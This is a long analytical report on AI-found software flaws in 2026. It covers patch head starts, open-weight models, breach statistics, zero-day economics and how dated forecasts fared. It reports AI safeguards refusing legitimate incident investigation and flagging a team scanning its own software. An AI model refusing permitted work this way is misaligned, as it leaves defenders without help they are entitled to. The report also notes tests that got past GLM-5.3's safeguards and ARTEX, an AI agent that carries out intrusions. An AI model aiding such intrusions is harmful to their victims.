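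Few of the reported flaws had been fixed by the end of August. If fixes came at a steady pace between Anthropic's counts in May and November, maintainers had fixed about 400 of roughly 3,700 reported flaws when GLM-5.3 became available. Companies searching their own products did better. Mozilla, for example, made hundreds of fixes to Firefox.

Pictor's volunteers fixed the flaw well within the head start, but the hospital didn't install the fix until September 14, about two and a half weeks after attackers could first download GLM-5.3. If someone had reported the flaw on April 7 instead of May 4 and everyone had worked at the same speed, the hospital would have installed the fix ten days before attackers could download the model.

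The 143 days are only an estimate of the head start. Glasswing's partners had the model some weeks before the announcement, so their lead was longer. The head start may have been much shorter against a government or company with a private model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that the Chinese security company 360 Technology said in June that it had built its own version of Mythos.

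Even a short head start helped with the flaws that maintainers repaired in time. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April without effective safeguards, attackers would have had it on the same day as Mozilla. Z.ai's two-week delay offered far less protection, since even Pictor's fairly quick volunteers needed four weeks to write a fix.

Each stronger closed model gives defenders another head start, because it finds flaws that earlier models missed, as happened in OpenAI's second search of Linux. Defenders can therefore stay ahead as long as the lag lasts, but each time they have perhaps four to seven months to find the flaws, fix them and install the fixes.

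How long the lag lasts depends partly on how developers of open-weight models catch up. If they rely heavily on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, keeping the stronger model private should slow them down. The security company Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of two US models. But Lawfare doubts that distillation explains everything, and quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who thought it could not account for the performance of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at producing complete exploits, although Anthropic had never offered Mythos Preview to the public. This suggests that restricting one model doesn't prevent others from reaching its level, though GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, could have learned from other closed models.

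### Which side has the better position?

Defenders have some advantages that don't depend on having a better model. A company that keeps its source code private can let a model read it, while an attacker has to work from the finished program or test the website from outside. Linux, curl and other open-source projects don't have this advantage, because attackers can read their source code too.

Developers can also search new code for flaws before they release it, when no user has to install the fix. This doesn't help with software already in use, such as the code in a digital picture frame whose maker has gone out of business.

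Defenders also have permission to test. A bank can let a model attack a copy of its network for a week, with all the passwords and diagrams the model needs, and nobody gets in trouble if something crashes. An attacker on the real network has to avoid being noticed, and one clumsy attempt can give the attack away.

An attacker, on the other hand, may need only one flaw. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and the defender has a 95% chance of finding each one. At least one will escape the defender 64% of the time. If the attacker has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker will find one that escaped about 40% of the time:

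1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)²⁰ ≈ 40%

The attacker would almost certainly find something without the defender's search, so the search helps a lot even though it is incomplete. The 40% figure is probably too high when both sides use similar models, because a flaw that one model misses is likely to be hard for the other to find. When an attack needs several flaws in sequence, defenders can stop it by fixing any one of them.

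Attackers also don't have to fix anything. Someone who gets 45 reports from a model can try the most promising and ignore the rest, whereas curl's maintainers had to assess all 45. An attacker doesn't have to check whether a fix breaks the hospital's viewer, or adapt it to five older versions. A faster search therefore helps an attacker immediately, but a maintainer still has to assess the reports and fix the flaws.

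These advantages vary by organization. Google has most of the defenders' advantages with Chrome, so it gains a great deal from having a strong model early. A volunteer project has few of them and is exposed to most of the attackers' advantages.

### Open-weight models for defenders without special access

An open-weight model may be the strongest one that defenders outside programs such as Glasswing can use freely. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as a cheaper way for companies to look for hidden flaws in their systems. Companies can run it on their own machines without sending their code to another company, and no provider can withdraw it. It is too large for a laptop, but a company can rent the hardware.

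In AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models always solved. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A small company could therefore afford many more searches with the cheaper models, but criminals would save just as much.

Closed models also refuse some legitimate work, because a request to investigate an attack can look like a request to carry one out. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a breach involving OpenAI's models. Axios reports that US models' safeguards kept them from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. The AI researcher Andrew Ng writes in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged a request from his team to scan their own software. Special-access programs can solve this for organizations that have already joined, but a company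 in the middle of a break-in can't wait for its application to be approved.

Z.ai calls its approach an "open shield". It offers open-source maintainers free scans, and on the day it announced GLM-5.3 it opened a public site about the flaws its models had found. According to Axios, Z.ai claims to have found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 rated high or critical, with some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Maintainers might rate fewer of them as serious, as they did with Anthropic's findings. The total also doesn't show how many have a fix.

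Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. OpenAI can ban a customer it catches attacking people, but Z.ai cannot see who is running GLM-5.3 on a private machine. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They acknowledge that the model's abilities can also help defenders.

Attackers have done less with these models than the tests might suggest. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing GLM-5.2, but that many of the AI-made exploits seen in real attacks weren't very good. Nobody had publicly blamed a serious attack on GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after its release, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (cited in Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). This is weak evidence of safety, because victims rarely know which model an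 attacker used and investigations take longer than a month.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the debate should move beyond keeping the best models away from attackers. But defenders need more than a model. The hospital could rent a computer, run GLM-5.3 on its scan viewer and find Pictor's flaw itself, but it would still have to wait for the manufacturer to send a repaired version.

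## Do more zero-days matter if most break-ins use known flaws and stolen passwords?

While the hospital waits for its repaired viewer, an attacker who wants its patient records may not need Pictor's flaw at all. The attacker can phone the help desk, pretend to be a doctor and ask for a new password. A common objection to the prediction starts from cases like this:

- Attackers take the cheapest way in.
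- Known flaws, stolen passwords and deception are cheap and plentiful.
- A larger supply of zero-days will therefore change little.

*M-Trends 2026*, the annual report from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, comes close to this position. It attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to human and systemic failures.

### How break-ins began in 2025

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including insurers, police and forensic firms. It covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, and counts an incident as a breach only if someone unauthorized definitely obtained data. The shares below come from 19,905 of these breaches, because Verizon left out those that began with a mistake or with people misusing their own access. Mandiant used only those of its own 2025 investigations in which it could identify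 how the attackers got in.

| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing (Mandiant: by email only) | 16% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Deception in conversation, often by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Access gained by an earlier intruder | Not listed | 10% |

The objection is out of date where it ranks stolen passwords above flaws. Exploited flaws have led Mandiant's list for six years. They now lead Verizon's for the first time in 19 editions, up from 20% in the previous edition, which DomainTools reviewed. The figure for stolen credentials fell partly because Verizon now counts deception in conversation separately, as Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026) explains. But even together, stolen credentials and this kind of deception make up only 19%.

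Neither report separates zero-days from known flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found that attackers had used about 29% of 2025's newly exploited flaws on or before the day the CVE was published. If every exploited flaw led to the same number of break-ins, about 9% of the breaches Verizon counted (29% of 31%) would have begun that way. The true share could be higher, since the three flaws Mandiant saw most often all started as zero-days, or lower, since many victims of such flaws are attacked only after the fix is out.

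Attackers have plenty of known flaws to exploit. Organizations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's known-exploited list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI for the rise in exploitation. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the data cover November 2024 to October 2025. That period ended months before Mythos Preview, so AI could hardly have been the main cause.

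### Why the shares differ, and what they leave out

The recorded cause of a break-in depends on how far back the investigator traces it. Suppose an attacker uses Pictor's flaw to enter the hospital's scan viewer, copies some staff passwords and sells them to a ransomware gang, which logs in a week later. An investigator who finds only the login will record stolen credentials. One who discovers the seller will record an earlier intruder, and one who also works out how the seller got in will record an exploited flaw.

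The two reports also cover different events. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in only 40% of its investigations, so many of the others might not count as breaches in Verizon's report. Mandiant counts an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE, which leaves out mistakes in a company's own website. Mandiant's clients can afford specialist investigators and may be harder to break into with a simple phishing email.

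How attackers get in also varies by industry. In Verizon's data, 38% of breaches in manufacturing began with an exploited flaw, compared with 20% in healthcare, so an average across all industries is a poor guide to how an attacker would get into a particular hospital.

Both reports miss break-ins that nobody noticed, which probably involve zero-days more often than the detected ones do. A spy who uses an unknown flaw in a firewall may leave almost no trace, while a ransomware gang reveals itself by demanding payment. In the espionage cases Mandiant investigated, the intruders had typically been inside for about four months before anyone noticed.

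### A zero-day is expensive once

Attackers who choose the easiest way in may still use zero-days if they want many victims. Deceiving a help desk takes work for every company, while finding a zero-day in a widely used product takes a lot of work once and little more for each further company attacked.

Suppose a gang spends $500 on each company it enters by phone. A zero-day would cost it $100,000 to find and turn into an exploit, plus $50 per victim. The zero-day becomes the cheaper choice when the number of victims exceeds:

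100,000 ÷ (500 − 50) ≈ 222

If AI cuts the initial cost to $5,000, that number falls to about 11. These prices are invented, but OpenAI's bill for its second Linux search, about $1,280 per exploitable flaw, shows that the initial cost can become very low. (Those exploits need an account on the machine first, so they would not get a stranger in.)

Some criminals already use zero-days. Charrier and colleagues describe a gang that began using a flaw in Oracle's business software in August 2025, weeks before a fix was available, and later sent extortion emails to executives at many organizations. They attribute nine of the 90 zero-days of 2025 to financially motivated groups, up from five in 2024.

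VulnCheck (2026) reports that 56.4% of the 2025 CVEs linked to ransomware first became known through zero-day attacks, while Charrier and colleagues know of only two zero-days in attacks that led to ransomware. The two counts may be compatible, because a ransomware gang can adopt a flaw that spies used first. VulnCheck would count that flaw even if the gang never had it as a zero-day.

Most criminals still seem to use familiar methods, even when they use AI. Verizon examined malware and other tools that attackers had developed with AI's help, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved an uncommon technique.

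### Has the number of exploited flaws risen?

Clubic, a French technology site, reported in November 2026 that attackers had exploited a steady 1.4% or so of CVEs, although the year's total had more than doubled. That sounds reassuring, but a constant share of a doubled total is twice as many exploited flaws:

exploited flaws = share × total

At 1.4%, 48,000 CVEs would include 672 exploited flaws, and 96,000 would include 1,344. Whether the number really doubled depends on whether the share stayed constant, and over a longer period it did not. VulnCheck's counts give:

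| Period | Newly exploited flaws | As a share of new CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 432 | 1.9% |
| Second half of 2025 | 452 | about 1.9% |
| First half of 2026 | 495 | 1.4% |

The first and last shares are from VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and the count of 432 is from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation*. Subtracting that count from the full-year total of 884 gives the middle row. The number of exploited flaws rose by 15% in a year and by 10% in six months, but Garrity (2026) calculates in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that new CVEs rose by 45% in the same six months.

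Even the 10% may overstate the change in attackers' behavior, because as more people watch for exploitation, they will record more of it. VulnCheck itself issued the CVE numbers for 34 of the 495 flaws, and it runs deliberately vulnerable machines to detect attacks.

The share is also easy to misread because it compares flaws first seen in attacks during a period with CVEs published in that period, and these are often different flaws. According to VulnCheck, only 47.7% of the 884 flaws first seen in attacks in 2025 had a CVE number from that year. A sudden rise in new CVEs therefore lowers the share even if attackers change nothing.

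Garrity avoids this problem by counting flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. Rapid7 (2026) used stricter criteria and also found little change in the number of exploited flaws. In the second quarter of 2026, the number of new high- and critical-severity flaws doubled from a year earlier to 8,539, while newly exploited flaws stayed at around 40.

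This is good evidence that attackers did not keep up with the flow of new flaws in early 2026. It is weak evidence about the rest of the year, because the steepest rise in CVEs began in July. Epoch AI counted 106,057 CVEs through November. If attackers had exploited 1.4% of them, the total would be about 1,500 newly exploited flaws, two-thirds more than in all of 2025. At the first-half pace, the total would be about 900, or less than 0.9%. Clubic's figure would settle the question if it covered the whole year, but it matches VulnCheck's figure for the first half and may just repeat it.

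In June, FIRST forecast that the number of flaws needing an urgent response would stay level through the end of 2026, according to Help Net Security.

### Who has most to lose from cheaper zero-days

A bank that trains its help desk, requires a second login step and installs fixes within days has closed most of the easy ways in. A zero-day is one of the few options left for an attacker who wants to break into that particular bank. The objection that most break-ins don't need zero-days is therefore weakest for well-defended organizations, which may also be the ones whose failure would do the most damage.

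Charrier and colleagues attributed more of the 2025 zero-days to commercial spyware companies than to traditional state espionage groups, and they attributed at least 10 to groups linked to China. These attackers want access to specific phones and networks, and they can pay for it.

They also favor edge devices, such as firewalls and the gateways that let staff connect from home. These devices sit between the internet and an internal network, so strangers can reach them by design, and they usually can't run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers. A second login step doesn't help if the flaw lets an attacker skip the login. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in edge devices in 2025 and think they missed some. State espionage groups used just over half of the zero-days attributed to them against edge devices and security products. DomainTools reports that edge devices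 and remote-access gateways accounted for 22% of exploited flaws in the previous edition of Verizon's report.

Zero-days can still harm less careful organizations after a fix is available. Mandiant's parent company tracked at least four groups that probably used a flaw in SAP's business software before there was a fix, and six more that used it afterwards. It saw at least two groups use a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the fix, and three after. Every zero-day that gets a fix becomes an N-day, a known flaw that attackers can use with little effort, so it is a mistake to treat zero-days and known flaws as alternatives.

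### What limits the attackers

More ways to break in don't necessarily lead to more victims. Attackers still have to choose targets, find valuable data, negotiate and collect the money. Verizon reports that 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay, and that the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. A gang that already has more ways to break in than it can use gains little from another. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication has stayed at about 200, which suggests that many attackers are in this position, though slow or incomplete reporting could also keep the count level.

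AI may loosen this limit as well. In July 2026 a developer released ARTEX, a free program that connects to a language model and carries out most stages of an intrusion after a user states a goal in plain language. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), people with little skill can use it against many targets at once, and some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. If one person can run ten intrusions at once, an extra way in becomes more useful to them.

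Layered defense is the other answer to fears about zero-days. If the hospital keeps the scan viewer on a separate part of its network, an intruder who enters through Pictor or with a doctor's password is stuck there. Backups help after either attack. A hospital with a limited budget may do better to spend it on these measures than on guessing which flaw comes next.

Layered defenses work less well when the flaw is in one of the layers. An attacker who takes over the firewall may control the barrier meant to contain a break-in. Garrity found that attackers exploited flaws in security tools and device-management systems faster than flaws in most other kinds of product. Mandiant reports that ransomware gangs now also target backups and login systems. A layer therefore protects the hospital only if it can withstand a direct attack.

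### Have attackers used zero-days found with AI?

The clearest public case dates from May 2026. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* reports that a criminal group used a language model to find a flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. The tool's code accepted something without checking it, and the group had an exploit that bypassed the second login step.

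Google discovered the exploit and thinks it may have prevented mass attacks. The OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026) also records the plan as detected and stopped. The case shows that criminals can find a zero-day with AI, but not that they have done much damage with one. It also shows that attackers can use flaws and stolen passwords together. The exploit skips the second login step, but an attacker normally still needs the password for the first, so a zero-day like this makes stolen passwords more useful.

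Attackers have also used flaws that researchers found with AI. Garrity combined two lists of such flaws, 1,061 in all, and found evidence that 14 (1.3%) had been exploited. That share is not clearly different from the share for CVEs in general, and neither is the two out of 442 for flaws found by Anthropic. Defenders found the exploited flaws with AI, and attackers may have learned of them only from the fixes or public notices.

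Attacks carried out by AI agents are better documented, but an agent can use an old flaw or a stolen password as easily as a zero-day. Switzerland has confirmed five attacks that used AI agents. Four succeeded, including two on operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The FBI links ARTEX to the theft of about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions and to a compromise of a ConnectWise backup service that made it possible to reach more than 2,250 customers' systems.

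Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* describes these intrusions as "logging in, not breaking in", since the attackers often used access that organizations had already granted to suppliers or software. AI has made attacks faster, but many attackers have used that speed to get in by ordinary means, which supports the objection. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarizes a second FBI warning from December.

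Intruders have probably used flaws found by AI more often than the public record shows. Investigators can often establish which flaw an intruder used, but they can rarely tell from the flaw itself whether a person or a model found it.

### How the November intruders got in

A series of attacks on US agencies and large companies in November 2026 led to speculation that AI-found zero-days had arrived in earnest. The table lists what officials, companies and reporters' sources have disclosed about the way in, mostly as collected by Ma (2026), in *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks*:

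| Target | Way in |
|---|---|
| Air Force's Cloud One platform | Software flaw |
| Websites of at least 178 organizations | Flaw in Optimizely, a service they all used |
| Expedia | Outside data provider |
| CIA and two other intelligence agencies | Not disclosed |
| FBI's national crime database | Not disclosed |
| FIFA | Not disclosed |
| Treasury's financial-crimes office, FinCEN | Not disclosed |

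Two of the seven involved a software flaw, and no public account identifies either flaw as a zero-day or as found with AI. The Optimizely attack still shows why one flaw can be worth a high price. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the attackers inserted malicious code through Optimizely into the sites of CNN, Zoom, Equifax and others, without having to break into each company separately.

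The government cases are harder to judge. Associated Press' *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack* (2026) reports that it was unclear who was responsible or what information they had obtained. FinCEN disconnected systems while it investigated (Arghire, 2026, *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident*). Officials did not describe the agency incidents as part of a wider attack (Ancell, 2026, *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach*). The table leaves out that month's outages because officials told Congress they were not attacks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*).

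Cloud One is the most serious of the known cases. The intruders reached the part of the platform that controls everything else. That access could in theory let them check the status of military aircraft. Ma, citing Reuters, adds that the Air Force found the breach during an upgrade and did not know how far the intruders had gone. Outsiders don't know whether a fix for the flaw already existed, so they can't tell whether faster patching would have kept the intruders out.

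## Which dated predictions have been made, and how have they fared?

The names people coined for the flood of flaws refer to different events. Hendrix and Faler report that security insiders had been using "Vulnpocalypse" for months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The Wall Street Journal used "Bugmageddon" that month, and J.P. Morgan's Michael Cembalest used "Patchmageddon" in July. By October, some in the industry were using "Breachpocalypse" for the wave of break-ins they feared would come next. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a manager for vulnerability response at CISA, recalled a speaker who wanted to "kill" the word "Vulnpocalypse" because it wasn't accurate. She added that people find it harder to act on a serious threat when its name makes it sound unsolvable.

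Counts, backlogs and harm can rise independently, so predictions about them need separate scores.

### Three essays from before Mythos

Schneier, Adkins and Evron warned in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (October 2025) that attackers' abilities could accelerate beyond anyone's capacity to handle them. They also imagined how defenders might respond, with companies eventually repairing the software they use without waiting for its maker. That would help the hospital, but they concede that it raises questions about whether such patches are correct and who is liable for them. They give no dates and call all of this speculation, so it can't be scored. Some of their evidence was also weaker than it looked, because the organizers of DARPA's contest had planted the 54 "new" flaws the essay cites.

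*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, January 2026) advises readers to assume that "in the near future" a group's ability to hack will depend on how much AI computing it can buy, not on how many hackers it employs. Heelan had given two models a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program for running web scripts, and asked for exploits in six scenarios. The models wrote more than 40. GPT-5.2 solved the hardest scenario in about three hours, for around $50.

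QuickJS is much simpler than the equivalent part of Chrome or Firefox, so Heelan asked AI companies to publish what a large budget could achieve against real targets such as Linux. OpenAI did so in November, reporting 948 exploits for $1.21 million, which supports the prediction for writing exploits. The prediction is less certain for the rest of a break-in, because a model can't rely on trial and error inside a victim's network, where one mistake can get it thrown out. Tools such as ARTEX now carry out many of the remaining steps, though people still choose the targets and supervise.

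In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Ptacek (2026) made a bolder prediction that "within the next few months" much of the most important research would consist of pointing an agent at a program's code and asking for zero-days. The essay appeared on March 30, eight days before the Mythos announcement, according to *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition* (2026), a reply on jericho.blog. Anthropic soon described almost exactly that procedure. But Ptacek had interviewed Nicholas Carlini, who worked on it, so the forecast partly described work already under way.

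Ptacek also expected Chinese open-weight models to have the same abilities in nine months, by the end of December, but they needed less time. In June, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of February on AISI's narrow tasks, and in August GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

The essay was less accurate about severity. It warned open-source projects to expect a steady supply of verified, high-severity flaws that attackers could reliably exploit. Firefox did get many high-severity reports, but most of curl's accurately described minor problems. One expert Ptacek consulted doubted that models could master techniques nobody had written down. OpenAI's Linux search is evidence against this, since its system used at least ten previously unknown techniques.

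### Why FIRST's forecast was too low

FIRST, the association that maintains the severity scores, made the predictions that are easiest to check. On February 11 it forecast a median of 59,427 new CVEs for 2026, with a 90% chance of a total between 30,012 and 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) reports that FIRST also called 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible". On June 15 FIRST raised the central figure to about 66,000, according to the *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* (2026) from moda, Taiwan's digital ministry.

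Epoch AI's monthly totals imply that the actual CVE count passed 59,427 around September 6 and 66,000 about two weeks later. It had reached 106,057 by the end of November. At November's pace, it would pass 117,673, the top of FIRST's very wide range, around December 21. It will stay within that range only if December has about a third fewer CVEs than November.

The February forecast was close at first. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counted 20,293 CVEs from January to April, 4% more than if FIRST's median forecast of 59,427 for the year were spread evenly. Gamblin says the count was already 46% above the forecast by then, but compares it with a different model, which predicted 43,757 for the year.

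Gamblin fitted a new model to the data through April. It predicted 65,632 for the year, almost the same as FIRST's June figure, and its monthly forecasts show when it failed:

| Month of 2026 | Forecast in May | Actual CVEs | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 5,498 | 7,815 | 1.4 |
| July | 5,761 | 9,756 | 1.7 |
| September | 5,736 | 14,922 | 2.6 |
| October | 5,784 | 17,001 | 2.9 |
| November | 5,593 | 17,223 | 3.1 |

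The model assumed that organizations would keep publishing CVEs as they had in the spring. Gamblin even thought growth might slow, because most of it had come from GitHub and VulnCheck, and GitHub would eventually run out of old flaws to add. Instead, Microsoft and other large vendors began publishing hundreds of flaws at a time.

In the May update, Gamblin put AI's share of CVEs below 1% but expected AI-assisted searching to become important in the second half of the year. The model could not reflect that expectation because it only extended past counts.

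### Curl passes 50, then 55

Daniel Stenberg's forecast for curl failed for a similar reason. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 22, 2026), Stenberg wrote that the project might publish "closer to 50" vulnerabilities in 2026 if the trend held. In late May the project estimated 55. *Daniel's week* (September 18, 2026) reports that curl had published 45 by then and was preparing at least 20 more, and Stenberg doubted that the year's total would be below 80.

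According to *Daniel's week* (October 16, 2026), the October release added 24. That brought the total to 69. *Daniel's week* (December 5, 2026) lists another 19 for the release on December 9, which would make the total 88, or 76% more than the April forecast.

Stenberg had assumed a steady trend. In April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities. By late October, he was receiving about 10 reports a day.

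It is much less clear that curl's users are in more danger. One flaw fixed in October can let an attacker take control of a computer over the network, but Stenberg writes that this would require a long run of bad luck.

### Who expected maintainers to fall behind, and who didn't

Predictions about repair seldom come with a date. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026), published on April 28 by the British think tank BISI, is an exception. Chmura considered a rapid rise in discovered flaws over the next three months "highly likely" and repair bottlenecks in the same period "likely", particularly in open-source and older systems. Chmura also saw a "realistic possibility" that no immediate surge in large AI-driven attacks would follow.

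All of this fits what happened by late July. CVEs rose quickly, Anthropic's list of reported but unfixed flaws kept growing, and the number of newly exploited flaws changed little. Chmura deserves credit for treating discovery, repair and attacks separately. But British government analysts use "realistic possibility" to mean a chance of roughly 40% to 50%. If Chmura meant the same, that part of the forecast would have looked reasonable whatever happened.

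In April, Mozilla predicted the opposite in *The zero-days are numbered*, saying that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will finally be able to find them all. The prediction has no deadline, so the 81 high-severity flaws that GPT-6 Cyber later found in Firefox don't refute it.

A narrower claim in the same post is easier to test. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it doubted that future models would reveal kinds of flaw that people can't understand. This fits Stenberg's experience with curl, where AI tools have found many errors but none of a new type. Mozilla warns in a footnote that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to follow, and the difficulty of finding flaws may grow as fast as the tools improve.

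Anthropic's forecast combines the two views. According to the website mythos.one, the company said in April that the transition might be "tumultuous" but that it expected defenders to benefit most in the end, as they had from fuzzers. It also said that defending the world's infrastructure might take years. Almost any outcome in a given year fits this forecast, because it allows for both a difficult transition and a later recovery.

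### What the Five Eyes meant by "months"

The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On June 22, leaders of their cybersecurity agencies wrote that AI would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) reads, "The timeline is not years, it is months", but it gives no criteria for recognizing the transformation.

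Reporters understood the warning differently. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took it to mean that the best models' hacking abilities would become broadly available. That had largely happened by late August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3, though it was still well behind the best closed models at writing exploits. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* took it to mean that AI would dramatically accelerate threats. The FBI and the Swiss government have since described fast attacks by AI agents, but there is no good measure of how much they have added to total damage.

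FIRST made a more precise prediction about danger in its June report. According to Help Net Security, it expected the number of new CVEs to rise through the end of 2026, while the number of flaws that attackers use, or soon will, stayed level. By VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws, that was roughly right in the first half of the year, but the second half will be a much harder test.

The same report predicted that people who maintain code would have about twice as much work. This estimate was too low for the Linux kernel, where developers were soon fixing three times as many CVEs per version.

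### Predictions for 2027

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, reportedly wrote on November 14 that a "vulnerability tsunami" would arrive "in just a few months" and leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Hendrix and Faler took the quotation from the newspaper The Express and did not see the original post.

*AI Could Find Flaws Faster Than IT Can Patch in 2027* (Lojo, 2026) states its prediction in the headline. On a loose reading, the prediction was already true before Lojo published it on November 25. In 2025, before AI was finding flaws on today's scale, organizations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's known-exploited list.

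Early views also differ on whether the flood of reports has peaked. On October 20, Stenberg did not expect it to ease within several months, while Linus Torvalds saw signs in November that it had peaked for Linux. Curl then had a quiet week, with eight new reports and no confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *Daniel's week* (November 21, 2026). Two weeks later, OSS Scanner sent curl another 25 findings, all rated low, which the team postponed until after the December release. Most reports now go to curl's public tracker, which makes them harder to count.

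The table gives the position on December 5, 2026:

| Forecaster and date | Subject | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier, Adkins and Evron, October 2025 | Harm | Attacks could outrun people's ability to handle them | No date | Can't be scored |
| Heelan, January | Attackers' abilities | Computing will limit hacking groups, not staff | "Near future" | True for exploits, unclear for whole break-ins |
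| FIRST, February | Count | Median of 59,427 CVEs in 2026 | December 31, 2026 | Far too low |
| Ptacek, March | Attackers' abilities | Open-weight models catch up in nine months | December 30, 2026 | True, months early |
| Anthropic, April | Harm | Tumult first, then an advantage for defenders | No date | Can't be scored |
| Mozilla, April | Count | Defenders will find all the defects | No date | Not yet true |
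| Stenberg, April | Count | About 50 curl vulnerabilities in 2026 | December 31, 2026 | Too low: 69, with 19 more pending |
| Chmura, April | Backlog | Repair bottlenecks are likely | Late July 2026 | True |
| FIRST, June | Count | About 66,000 CVEs in 2026 | December 31, 2026 | Far too low |
| FIRST, June | Harm | Urgent flaws stay level | December 31, 2026 | Roughly true through June |
| Five Eyes, June | Attackers' abilities | Transformation within months | No exact date | Depends on the reading |
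| Clinton, November | Backlog and harm | Too little time to patch infrastructure | Early 2027 | Open |

The forecasts of flaw discovery that missed were all too conservative. Gamblin, Stenberg and FIRST expected too few flaws, and Ptacek expected open-weight models to take longer than they did. The predictions of harm have no comparable record, because most give neither an amount nor a date.

### What the forecasters stand to gain

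Anthropic sells the models that find the flaws, so warning of a coming flood also gives security teams a reason to apply for access. Mozilla wants people to trust Firefox, so it benefits from announcing that defenders can win. The Five Eyes agencies advise governments and companies on security, and in their statement they urge leaders to give security chiefs more "authority and resources".

Stenberg and a few colleagues sell support for curl, and Stenberg says customers pay partly for secure releases. A high forecast might bring in business or make curl look unsafe, but either way the forecast was too low. *The Era of AI-Led Vulnerability Research With Tom Ptacek* introduces Ptacek as working at Fly.io, a cloud-hosting company, so he has less to gain from fear of zero-days than someone who sells protection against them.

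These interests don't explain the errors in the counts, since a forecaster trying to cause alarm would have guessed too high. Anthropic, Mozilla and the Five Eyes agencies have more at stake, and their predictions are hard to prove wrong. That may just be the normal caution of large organizations, but their predictions should carry less weight until they include something measurable.

### Two vague predictions made checkable

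Anthropic's "tumultuous" transition could become two statements about VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws, which was 495 for the first half of 2026:

- In at least one half-year before the end of 2027, the count will exceed 990.
- In the second half of 2029, it will be below 495.

If the count never reached 990, the transition would have been calmer than Anthropic feared. If it passed 990 and stayed above it, the promised advantage for defenders would be late. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, and the count could rise just because VulnCheck detected more attacks, so it is worth checking that another firm's count moved the same way.

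Lojo's headline is about IT teams, so the test should measure how well they install fixes, and not how quickly maintainers write them. Verizon's annual report already tracks this, and the 2028 edition should cover most of 2027:

- By June 30, 2028, Verizon will report that organizations fully repaired less than 20% of the flaws on CISA's known-exploited list.

The figure had already fallen from 38% to 26% in a year, so a further drop to 20% would not be extreme. Attackers are known to use every flaw on that list, so the share fixed is a better test than the total number of CVEs. If that share rose above 26% while AI kept finding more flaws, IT teams would be catching up on the flaws that most need fixing.
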